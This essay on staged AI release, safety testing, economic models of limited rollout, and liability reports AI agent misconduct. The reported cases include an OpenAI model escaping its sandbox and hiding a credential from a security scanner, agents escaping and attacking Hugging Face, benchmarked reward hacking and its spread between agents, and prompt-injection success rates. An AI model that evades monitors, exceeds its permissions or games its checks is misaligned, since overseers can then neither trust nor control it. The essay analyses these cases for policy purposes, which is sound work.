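Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to posts on the social network X. Late on the evening of 7 July 2025, a software change restored old instructions for Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the post it was answering. The next day Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI's staff noticed the problem that morning, but the change was live for 16 hours before they disabled the chatbot. In its explanation,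 as Engadget reported it, xAI did not mention testing the change beforehand.

Engineers experimented with the instructions until they identified the lines responsible, and xAI then removed the old code and published the new instructions. The repair was less complete than it seemed. A week later, Willison (2025) quoted a statement from xAI about two more faults. When asked for its surname, the new Grok 4 searched the internet and found the jokes about "MechaHitler", which had spread across the web and were still there after xAI removed the faulty code. When asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk had said.

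Grok had also failed in May 2025, when it denied the Holocaust and repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) notes that xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the instructions. It also recalls Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew after users baited it into praising Hitler in less than 24 hours. The industry had therefore known for nine years what can happen when a chatbot on a social network copies its users.

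The failure of January 2026 was much worse. Users of X asked Grok to alter photographs of real people so that they appeared undressed or in sexual poses, and Grok posted the results. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used an AI tool to classify a sample of 20,000 of Grok's images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of them, or 65 percent, were sexualised, which implies about 3 million among the 4.6 million images Grok had made. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives the period as 11 days and the estimated number of sexualised images of children as 23,000.

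With a random sample of that size, chance would shift the total by only about 1 percent either way. The larger doubts are whether the AI tool labelled the images correctly and how many showed real people, which the estimate does not separate out. Even half the estimated total would be very large. The figure for children is less precise because it rests on about 100 images in the sample.

A tester could have discovered this fault at once, without mass use, by asking Grok for such a picture. After release, the images were on public display, so detecting the fault took no sophisticated system, but xAI was still slow to act. On 9 January it limited the editing of existing images to paying users, and X restricted the undressing of real people five days later. Restricting new images could not retrieve the ones already made. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), was still issuing updates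 on its Grok investigation in October.

### A long-running model inside OpenAI

A case from mid-2026 went better. OpenAI had given a limited group of employees access to a new model that could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes several kinds of misbehaviour that the company's tests had not covered. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a technical barrier, but this one kept trying. In one case, OpenAI had told it to post its results only on an internal messaging service, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and then posted them on a public website, following the benchmark's instructions. In another case, it disguised a password-like credential to get it past a security scanner, and wrote that this was its purpose.

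OpenAI paused access. It turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks and built a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately. When engineers replayed some of the original situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour and missed only minor cases. OpenAI then restored limited access. On 20 July it wrote that it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since. It did not disclose how long the misbehaviour had gone on before anyone noticed.

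The public post did no damage, but OpenAI could not take it back. Although OpenAI closed it quickly, other participants had already seen the technique it described, and six later record-breaking entries cite it, including one from a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.7.

This is good evidence that companies can learn from how a model is used. Detection, diagnosis, repair and withdrawal all seem to have worked, and OpenAI learned things that its tests hadn't shown. The case is much weaker evidence that companies can learn from releasing a model to the general public, since the users were employees and OpenAI was monitoring what the model did.

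Another episode that month shows that monitoring inside a company can fail too. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped their sandbox during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face. They had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its part five days later.

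### How often released agents cheat

Measurements from December 2026 suggest that different companies' models are not becoming safer at roughly the same pace, as they should if companies learn from their own releases and from one another's. The security company Gray Swan tests models after release and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One test covers reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on a task, for example by tampering with the program that scores its work. The agents face 25 scenarios, several times each. In one scenario, an agent told to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was using.

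| Model | Maker | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1 percent, and Faisal gives the margin of error as 1.2 to 7.8 percent. But a margin of that size could not explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table. Gray Swan sells private tests to AI developers, so it has an interest in staying on good terms with them, though it says it pays for the public tests itself.

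Some makers have improved. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1 percent with Opus 5 to 4.1 percent with Opus 5.5. Google's newer Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0 and 19.5 percent, far below Gemini 3.8 Flash, though the comparison is inexact because Flash models are Google's cheaper ones. These figures can't show whether the improvement came from watching the public use the models or from laboratory research.

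Lessons seem to spread slowly between companies, as some have apparently solved much of a problem that others still have. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, but the order changes in a test of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the agent reads. According to Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, two of Google's Gemini 4 models did best there, with attackers succeeding 2.3 and 2.5 percent of the time. Attackers succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3 percent of the time over 15 attacks. The cheating results therefore don't show that OpenAI and Anthropic are simply more careful than other companies.

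Companies have reasons to keep such solutions to themselves, since a reliable agent sells better than one that cheats. A public comparison at least shows customers which companies to avoid, and it gives those with poor scores a reason to catch up. But the comparison comes after release, and Gray Swan can only measure cheating that it recognises. AISI treats its counts of cheating as minimum figures because its automated monitor may miss cases.

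A low score for an agent working alone may also be a poor guide to how a team of agents will behave. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with six frontier models and 20,111 agents, on what happens when agents can see one another's work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated once they had seen a teammate do it. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent also cheated, and 34 percent still did when an AI reviewer had rejected it. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. A company that tests agents one at a time may therefore not see this behaviour until its customers run hundreds of them together.

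### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best-measured example of testing a new technology among the public. Their makers know how many miles the cars have driven, and governments count crashes by human drivers, so the safety of the two can be compared. Similar comparisons are harder for AI models because their use has no unit as convenient as the mile.

In December 2016 Uber began testing self-driving cars in San Francisco without the permit that California required. The state revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber moved them to Arizona, where the rules were much looser. On 18 March 2018 one of them killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe at night. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but had never identified her as a pedestrian.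 Its software did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety driver, whose job was to take over when necessary, was watching her phone.

Arizona's governor suspended Uber's self-driving tests eight days after the crash. The investigators blamed the driver's inattention, but also Uber's weak safety culture and the state's poor oversight. Their report gave every other maker of self-driving cars a detailed, independent account of what went wrong. Failures of other kinds of AI get no comparable investigation, so the public mostly learns about them from the companies that caused them.

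The crash that ended the robotaxi company Cruise shows why independent scrutiny matters. On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her too. The car stopped, but its software misclassified the impact as a side collision. The car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise left out the dragging when it first described the crash to officials and the press. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it found that the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. Cruise recalled all 950 cars and corrected the software within weeks, but it never regained the regulators' trust. In 2024 it admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxis.

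In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, concluded that test driving alone could not prove driverless cars safe before the public began to use them. They started from the human record of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a company would need 275 million miles without a death, by the same 3/*n* rule that applies to clean test records. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. To show that the cars cause 20 percent fewer deaths, the company would need about 11 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 500 years.

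Injuries are far more common than deaths, so evidence about them builds up faster. RAND estimated that showing a 20 percent improvement in injuries would take 161 million miles of driving. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. At the national rate that RAND used, human drivers would cause about 208 injuries over that distance, and a driver who was 82 percent safer would cause about 37. Luck can't plausibly explain a difference of that size. Waymo did the analysis itself, and choosing the right human drivers for comparison is difficult, but federal rules require companies to report crashes, so outsiders can check part of the work.

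The same miles provide much less evidence about deaths, because human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance, too few for a precise comparison. An average can also hide a particular weakness.

California found such a weakness in Waymo's driverless cars that month. On 5 November, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), three of the cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway. Another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections. Waymo replied that the construction incident had caused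 no collisions or injuries, and stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. According to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, it was the second time that year that safety problems had forced Waymo to halt freeway rides in California.

The DMV acted six days after the construction incident, before anyone was hurt, and left Waymo free to operate on city streets. It could limit the restriction this way because the state requires separate permits to test with a safety driver, to test without one and to serve the public. Companies must also report collisions and show that they can pay $5 million in damages. MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) notes that the restriction covered both the deployment permit and the permit for driverless testing, so Waymo could not keep using freeways by calling its rides tests.

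Advocates of releasing first can point out that, as RAND argued, nobody could have proved these cars safe without letting them drive among the public. But Waymo made its progress, which may already be sparing people injuries, under permits, with compulsory reports and an authority that could stop the cars, so this was not a case of companies simply releasing cars and waiting for lawsuits.

### Consent

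Driverless cars also show that a customer's consent doesn't cover everyone a product may harm. A Waymo passenger chooses the ride and accepts the company's terms, but Elaine Herzberg had not agreed to anything. Neither had the women whose photographs Grok altered, nor the person whom agents tried to trick into running malicious code during AISI's July test (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*).

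Even users may have given only limited consent to changes in a model. OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. The users in its A/B test had accepted the terms of service, but accepting those terms is not the same as agreeing to try a new personality. The company has since promised to announce even subtle updates and said it would sometimes add an "alpha" phase for people who volunteer.

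Research on human subjects follows stricter rules. The Common Rule, the main American regulation, generally requires an independent board to approve a study before it begins. The board checks that the researchers have minimised the risks, and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and knowledge. Researchers must tell participants what the study involves and let them leave at any time without penalty. The board can waive consent if the risk is minimal and the study would be impracticable without the waiver.

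These rules apply mainly to research that the federal government funds or conducts, and only to work meant to produce general knowledge. A university would probably need approval to use federal money to study whether a flattering chatbot changes people's decisions, but a company usually doesn't need approval to change its chatbot to see whether customers like it better, even if the change reaches far more people.

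Extending the rules to every product update would be excessive, and might not have helped with GPT-4o. A review board could easily have judged the A/B test minimal risk, since OpenAI's own scores looked good. It might still have required useful precautions that would not have delayed the launch much, such as deciding in advance which results would stop the trial and telling users afterwards that they had taken part.

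Bystanders are a harder case, and the research rules offer them little protection. The rules cover research subjects, who are roughly the people a researcher collects information from or about, and a pedestrian near an experimental car may not count as one. Requiring everyone's consent would also be unworkable, because a single refusal could keep every driverless car off the road. Nobody asks pedestrians to consent to learner drivers either. The public accepts that risk through laws on licensing, insurance and conduct on the road, which its representatives can change.

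A closer precedent is emergency medicine, where a patient may be unconscious and unable to agree to an experimental treatment. American regulations allow some trials without consent, but only when the condition is life-threatening, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and the patient stands to benefit. The researchers must consult the community where the trial will take place, publish their plans and the risks beforehand and the results afterwards, and have an independent committee monitor the data.

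A robotaxi company could meet most of these conditions in a city, and if its cars really cause 82 percent fewer injury crashes, pedestrians benefit too. The developer of a frontier model would find this harder. The people at risk may live anywhere, many of them will gain nothing from the model, and no city council can represent them.

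## Releasing to a few users first

A company can also give a new model to a small group and decide about everyone else later. Like iterative deployment, this lets the company learn from real use, but it exposes fewer people if the model turns out to be harmful. Economists have studied how large the group should be and who should choose its size. Their answers depend on whether people learn about harm by using a technology or by waiting, and on whether anyone can undo a release.

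### The size of the first group

The May 2026 version of the model by Guerreiro and colleagues has two periods, a short run and a long run. In the first period the maker, who is more optimistic than society about the harm, either releases a new AI system to everyone or tests it on a limited group. In the second, it uses whatever it has learned to decide whether to sell the system or withdraw it. In slightly simplified notation, with benefits and harms in money, the symbols are:

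| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *N* | Number of people in society |
| *μ*₁ | Number of users in the first period |
| *u* | Benefit to one user in one period |
| *i* | Harm that a user should expect to suffer himself |
| *e*ₛ | Harm that each additional user does to each person, as society estimates it |
| *e*_d | The same harm as the maker estimates it, which is never more than *e*ₛ |
| *χ* | The maker's own exposure to that harm: 0 if it feels none, 1 if it suffers as much as one ordinary person |
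| *β* | Weight given to the second period, between 0 and 1 (the first period gets 1 − *β*) |
| *κ* | Smallest number of users that is certain to produce information about the harm |
| *α* | A number between 0 and 1, which is lower the more a small test teaches |

A customer who allows for the harm to himself will pay up to *u* − *i*, and the maker charges exactly that. It releases the system to everyone at once if

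*u* − *i* ≥ *χe*_d.

A planner who cares about the whole of society would do so only if

*u* − *i* ≥ (*N* + *χ*)*e*ₛ.

In a country of 100 million people, the planner counts the harm from each user 100 million times, while the maker counts it at most once. A maker with no exposure (*χ* = 0) never tests for harm to outsiders and releases anything that people will pay for. Real companies do test, perhaps because they fear for their reputation or expect lawsuits, so the model probably makes them look more reckless than they are.

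When immediate full release would do more harm than good, a small release may still be worthwhile for what it teaches. Let *L* be the expected net loss from each test user. For the maker, *L* is *i* + *χe*_d − *u*, and for the planner it is *i* + (*N* + *χ*)*e*ₛ − *u*. Let *G* be the net benefit per user that the decision-maker expects in the second period, counting zero for every case in which the news is bad enough to withdraw the system. The benefit-cost ratio of information is then

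*Λ* = [*β*/(1 − *β*)] × *G*/*L*.

The planner's *Λ* is lower than the maker's, because the planner counts the harm to everyone and also expects more of it.

Each additional test user costs *L* but raises the chance of learning, which is (*μ*₁/*κ*)^*α* for groups smaller than *κ*. The best test is the one at which the last user costs exactly as much as the information he adds is worth. Solving for that point gives

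*μ*₁ = *κ* × min{1, [*αΛN*/*κ*]^(1/(1 − *α*))}.

The test never exceeds *κ* users, since a larger one would teach nothing more.

Suppose that *α* is 0.5 and *κ* is a tenth of the population. The expression in square brackets is then 5*Λ*, and the exponent is 2. A maker with a *Λ* of 0.16 gets 0.8² = 0.64, so it tests on 64 percent of *κ*, or 6.4 percent of the population. A planner with a *Λ* of 0.08 gets 0.4² = 0.16, so it tests on 1.6 percent of the population. In a country of 100 million people, the maker tests on 6.4 million users and the planner on 1.6 million.

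The planner chooses a smaller test than the maker, with a 40 percent chance of producing information instead of 80 percent, because the planner thinks each test user does more harm. Measured in units of *L*, the net value of a test is *ΛN* times the chance of learning, minus the number of test users. With the planner's *Λ* of 0.08, the smaller test is worth 0.016*N*. The larger one is worth 0.08*N* × 0.8 − 0.064*N*, which is zero, so by the planner's estimate society would do equally well without the maker's test.

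How much the maker and the planner disagree depends heavily on *α*, which is unknown. They would disagree much less if it were 0.1. The maker would then test on about 1.3 percent of the population and the planner on 0.6 percent, and their chances of learning would be 82 and 76 percent.

The gap widens when customers overlook harm to themselves, as people who enjoy a flattering chatbot may. They will then pay the full *u*, so the maker loses the one market signal that might have restrained it.

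### Why a bill for the damage may not be enough

A government could let the maker choose the size of the test and charge it for any harm it causes. Guerreiro and colleagues show that if the maker and society share the same beliefs about the risk, the maker will make the choices society would want, because it expects to pay for all the harm that society expects to suffer.

The threat of having to pay for harm can fail to stop a bad release when the maker is more optimistic than society. Suppose a release is worth $100 million, and society sees a 2 percent chance that it will do $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $200 million, so the release is a bad idea. A maker who puts the chance at 0.5 percent expects to pay only $50 million, so it goes ahead in good faith, even though a court may later make it pay for all the damage. A maker that could never pay $10 billion has even less reason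 to hold back.

The government could instead charge makers in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm. That can correct the decision about final release, but the first test would still be too large, because an optimistic maker expects good news and so overvalues the test. A second charge could correct this, but it would have to be higher for more optimistic makers, which would give every maker a reason to pretend to be less optimistic than it is.

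Guerreiro and colleagues therefore favour a required test followed by a decision on release. The regulator caps the number of test users at the planner's *μ*₁. Every maker in the model is at least as optimistic as society, so none wants a smaller test than the cap allows. This lets the regulator set the cap without finding out what any maker believes. Financial regulators in more than 50 places already use a similar arrangement, the regulatory sandbox, in which firms try new products on a limited number of customers.

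The proof uses society's beliefs to evaluate every outcome, so the regulator's estimate of the harm is right by definition. Advocates of permissionless innovation would reject that assumption. If the regulator is too pessimistic, the cap is too tight and the public loses a good product. The regulator also has to know *α*, *κ* and *Λ*, which is roughly the kind of knowledge Wildavsky thought regulators rarely have.

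Guerreiro and colleagues have already changed their policy conclusion once. In the 2023 version, they let the maker choose how novel its system would be and assumed that a test on a tiny group would reveal all the harm. Approval was not enough in that model, because makers still designed systems that were too risky. Charging for harm worked if makers could pay in full. If they couldn't, required testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome when tests were cheap, even without approval before release. By March 2025, they had added disagreement about the risks and favored the required test followed by a decision.

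A real AI company chooses how risky a system to build and may also be too optimistic about it. The older paper gives a good reason to keep liability even where a regulator controls release, because approval comes too late to influence the design.

### Waiting, using and limiting growth

Other economists agree that uncertainty about harm should affect the speed of release, but disagree about whether it should speed release up or slow it down. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn about the harm as time passes, regardless of how many use the technology. In their model, a new technology raises growth but may lead to a disaster, after which some industries can't switch back to the old technology. Their example is language models in schools, which may be impossible to remove even if they turn out to harm learning.

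In their illustration, there is a 20 percent chance that the technology is of the disastrous kind. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. That probability falls with each year that passes without a disaster, to about 8 percent after 20 years and about 3 percent after 40. Industries should adopt the technology slowly at first, starting with those where it could do the least damage. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises annual growth from 2 to 2.6 percent, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8 percent.

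In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a faster-growing technology should be adopted more slowly when the possible damage is large. They assume that the damage grows with the technology's abilities, so a fast-growing technology does more harm when it goes wrong. With fast growth, the benefits lost to a few years' delay are also small compared with the gains that lie ahead. When the possible damage is small, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

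*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) instead assumes that people discover harm only by using the technology, and that more use makes discovery more likely. Suppose a system brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, and has a 30 percent chance of also doing harm of 4 in each. Using it in the first period loses 0.2 on average. But full use reveals whether the system is harmful, and if people can then stop, the second period is worth 0.7 on average. The total is a gain of 0.5, so it makes sense to start at once despite the expected loss in the first period.

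The same system loses 0.2 in each period if nobody can stop using it, and full adoption is then a mistake. When adoption is irreversible, Gans finds that the prospect of learning makes an optimist more cautious but can still lead a mild pessimist to try the system on part of the population. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), a column for general readers, he recommends running more small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage, instead of pausing.

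Both assumptions about learning are partly right for AI. Researchers can discover in a laboratory that a model can break into a network, but they will struggle to learn there how it would affect a school, because pupils and teachers change their behaviour once they have it.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both ways of learning. They assume that a company can't reverse an increase in scale, and that it cares too little about harm to others or gains too much from success. The regulator doesn't know what the company will learn, or how far its interests differ from the public's. They propose a cap on how much the company may expand in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. This gives society the best worst-case outcome. If the company expands more slowly than the cap allows, it has probably learned something bad, and the regulator would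 have wanted it to slow down too.

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), an earlier paper by the same economists, explains why the cap should be a firm limit. It examines what happens when the harm is rare and extreme. Every month without a disaster makes the company a little more confident, so it keeps expanding, even though the evidence would not justify this to anyone who counted the harm to the public. An ordinary tax on expansion can fail very badly in this case because the company's growing optimism keeps outweighing it, whereas a hard limit holds however optimistic the company becomes.

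| Work | How people learn | Can they go back? | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | By waiting | Often not | Adopt slowly |
| Gans | By using | Yes | Adopt sooner |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | By using, often in a small group | Yes | Require a limited test, then decide |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Both ways | No | Cap the rate of growth |

A government can't work out from this how fast AI companies should go today. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be and who should enforce it. They think the 2023 call for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments now looks premature.

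### Where the models break down

In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, harm grows in proportion to the number of users. That is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but not for a model that could help one person start an epidemic. For this kind of danger, who gets the model matters more than how many people get it. If one user in a million would try to start an epidemic, the planner's cautious test on 1.6 million people would have about an 80 percent chance of including at least one such user. A test on 10,000 randomly chosen people would have about a 1 percent chance, and vetting them would lower it further.

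When vetting keeps attackers out of the test group, the company learns little about what attackers would do. It can hire people to imitate them, as it does in red-teaming, but then it is relying on tests again.

A single careless user can also cause trouble unintentionally, as the UK AI Security Institute did in its July 2026 tests of Claude Mythos 5. Limiting the number of customers would not have prevented this.

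Releasing to a few users first also doesn't protect a model from theft. A company that serves a model to 50 customers from its own computers must protect the same file of weights as one that serves 50 million, and no regulator can recall a stolen copy.

Publishing the weights creates the same problem deliberately. Developers cannot easily limit publication to a few people, because any recipient can pass the weights on. Guerreiro and colleagues treat an irreversible release as a special case in which *β* is zero, so test results cannot inform a later decision. The regulator should then allow a release only if it expects from the start that the benefits will exceed the harm to everyone. A system that would deserve a trial if its release were reversible could therefore be forbidden.

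A company can avoid part of this difficulty by keeping the weights private at first. How long it should wait depends on the kind of harm. A few weeks may be enough to notice that a model is good at breaking into networks, but not to notice how it affects teenagers.

### From GPT-2 to Project Glasswing

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 is the best-known early attempt to release a model gradually. OpenAI worried that people would use the model to produce convincing false text on a large scale, so in February it published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

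This release limited the model's ability instead of the number of users. Anyone could download each version, and OpenAI couldn't recall any of them. The delay gave researchers about nine months to study the smaller versions, but they couldn't learn much from a small model about abilities that only a larger one has. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which may mean that the caution worked or that the model was never very dangerous.

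OpenAI also had only partial control over the wait. In August 2019 two graduate students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version of the full-size model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. A frontier model now costs far more than two students could raise, but other companies and governments can afford to train one.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a limited release in the stricter sense. The company gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations but not to the general public. Guerreiro and colleagues present this as the kind of trial their model predicts. They write that when they first presented their paper, many people found it implausible that a company would hold back a product to learn about risks to society.

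Glasswing supports that prediction only in part. In the economic model, the test users are ordinary customers who contribute only information. Many of the organisations in Glasswing maintain important software, and they could use Mythos to find and repair flaws before attackers had anything comparable. Their work can make a later release less harmful, as well as showing how harmful it would be. Koh and Sanguanmoo discuss this possibility separately. Slow growth is worth more if it gives people time to prepare as well as to learn.

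The strongest case for limited release of a model that is good at hacking seems to be that defenders can use a few months' head start to make lasting repairs. Once a program's maintainer has fixed a flaw and users have installed the update, the flaw stays fixed. There is no equally quick repair for biological weapons, because a vaccine against a new pathogen may take much longer to develop than any company is likely to wait.

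### Anthropic's pauses

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced more restrictions in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes models more capable.

The pause on release ends when the filters are good enough rather than on a fixed date, which is sensible because a fixed date could come before the filters worked. But Anthropic decides when they are good enough, and outsiders can't hold it to a particular standard. The company can also use its new models internally during the pause.

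The 14-day wait covers part of that gap. Using a new model to build its successor is one of the most consequential things a company can do with it. Two weeks is short, though longer than the UK AI Security Institute had to test GPT-6.2 Astra. How much the wait achieves depends on what Anthropic does with the time and whether it would wait longer after a bad result.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in training its next model would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so the company loses less than six weeks of progress.

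The value of a pause also depends on how much safety research achieves during it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured this. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's judgements to build a scenario in which a company that put all its computing power into safety research would need 2.9 months to halve the monthly risk of losing control of its AI. At that rate, a six-week pause spent entirely on safety research would lower the monthly risk by about 28 percent, and a 14-day pause by about 10 percent. These figures are guesses, but they suggest that short pauses bring modest benefits even when a company uses them well.

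A much longer programme does far better in the same scenario. The company first works only on safety, then develops its models at the usual pace while putting all its spare computing power into more safety research. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent at full speed to 8 percent, but customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. If safety research is less productive than this result assumes, the company can't keep both its limit on risk and its limit on delay.

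### Removing an ability before publishing the weights

The Chinese company Moonshot intended to publish the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it could not rely on a later pause. Instead, it removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, an October 2026 report by The Next Web, says this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent.

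Removing the material from the training data makes sense, because an ability the model lacks is harder to misuse than one blocked by a filter, which users of an open-weight model can remove. But without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.5 points over the previous model, and the removal reduced that gain by only 9.5 points, or about a sixth. A model that is generally good at programming can probably work out much of what the missing material would have taught it. Someone who has the weights can also retrain the model on that material.

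Moonshot released the model on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. During those 12 days, it could still have withdrawn or changed the model. This was a sort of limited release, though it restricted what people could do with the model rather than who could use it.

Anthropic's approach and Moonshot's fail in different ways. If Anthropic's filters turn out to be weak, the company can strengthen them or switch the model off, but the public has to trust it to notice and act. Anyone can examine Moonshot's model and check how much hacking ability is left, but if too much is left, nobody can do anything about the copies already in circulation.

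### Who gets the model first

The economists' models mostly treat users as interchangeable, so they offer little guidance on who should be in the first group. In practice, that may be the most contentious question, because a company that gives a powerful model to some users first can put the others at a disadvantage. If one bank can use the model to find flaws in its software and another can't, attackers have a reason to concentrate on the second bank. The first bank may also find other profitable uses for the model while its competitor waits.

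A company will be tempted to choose large customers, possible business partners or organisations whose approval it wants as its first users. These may also be good choices for safety, since a flaw in a widely used program endangers more people than a flaw in an obscure one. Outsiders can't easily tell which reason led to the choice. Publishing the criteria would help, as would reserving places for volunteers who maintain important free software and have no money to spend on AI. Letting officials choose wouldn't remove the problem, given how the US government used its powers over Anthropic's models in June.

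Selected users are also a poor sample of the public. Fifty security teams may find thousands of flaws in software without discovering that the model encourages a lonely teenager's delusions. If a fault affects one ordinary user in 100,000, a company would need about 300,000 ordinary users to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Even a large trial can miss a fault, as OpenAI's did when users liked the new, flattering version of GPT-4o.

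A company could deal with this by running different trials for different dangers. Security specialists could test the model's hacking abilities while volunteers from the public used a version without them for several months. OpenAI did something close to this with GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities. Acemoglu and Lensman recommend a similar division by industry, in which a regulator lets low-risk industries adopt a technology freely and makes high-risk ones wait. They show that a suitable policy of this kind does better than no regulation, though the regulator must know roughly which industries are risky.

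### Rivals who may not wait

A company that holds back alone gives up sales and may protect the public less than it hopes. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks before Anthropic announced its pause on general releases. Anthropic's pause can't protect anyone from Astra, but it can still prevent harm that Anthropic's own next model would have caused, especially if that model would have been more capable than anything on sale.

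According to Gan, the AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped advancing. A limited release of two or three months fits within that lead, especially if the company continues its research in the meantime, but a pause of several years would exceed it unless the rival agreed to pause too.

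The same advantage limits how much time defenders can gain. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones in hacking by only four to seven months, so extending a limited release beyond that may protect very little. Hospitals and town governments are often slow to update their computers and could still be exposed then.

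## Liability after harm

No check before release will prevent every harm. Liability lets people who are harmed demand payment from the developer, and the prospect of paying gives the developer a reason to be careful.

### How a claim works

Suppose a medical supplier uses an AI agent to collect unpaid bills. The agent can't find an invoice, so it breaks into a hospital's computers to look for it and corrupts the pharmacy's records. A patient receives the wrong dose of a drug and suffers kidney damage. She never chose to use the agent, and she wants its developer to pay.

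Her claim falls under tort law, the law on wrongs that injure other people, which in the United States is mostly state law. She has to show that she suffered harm, which is the easy part, and that the agent caused it. For causation, she must show that she would have received the right dose if the agent had stayed out of the hospital's computers, and that the link between its actions and her injury is close enough to make the developer responsible. The developer may reply that the supplier gave the agent too much freedom, or that a pharmacist should have noticed the error. She must usually also show that the developer was at fault or that its product was defective. If she succeeds, the court decides how much money would make up for her treatment, lost earnings and pain, say $2 million.

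Under negligence, she has to show that the developer was careless. A common test compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably have prevented. If a monitor costing $1 million a year would have prevented one such injury a year, the developer should have installed it. It is hard for her to find out what the developer knew, since most of the evidence is in its files.

Product liability focuses more on the product than on the company's conduct. The patient might argue that the agent's design was defective because a version that could not leave the supplier's own systems would have collected bills just as well. Strict product liability makes a company pay for a defect however careful it was. The California judge Roger Traynor argued for this rule in a 1944 case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle. He reasoned that manufacturers can guard against hazards that the public cannot,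 and can insure against the rest as a cost of doing business, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. But the rule covers only products, and American courts have traditionally treated software as a service.

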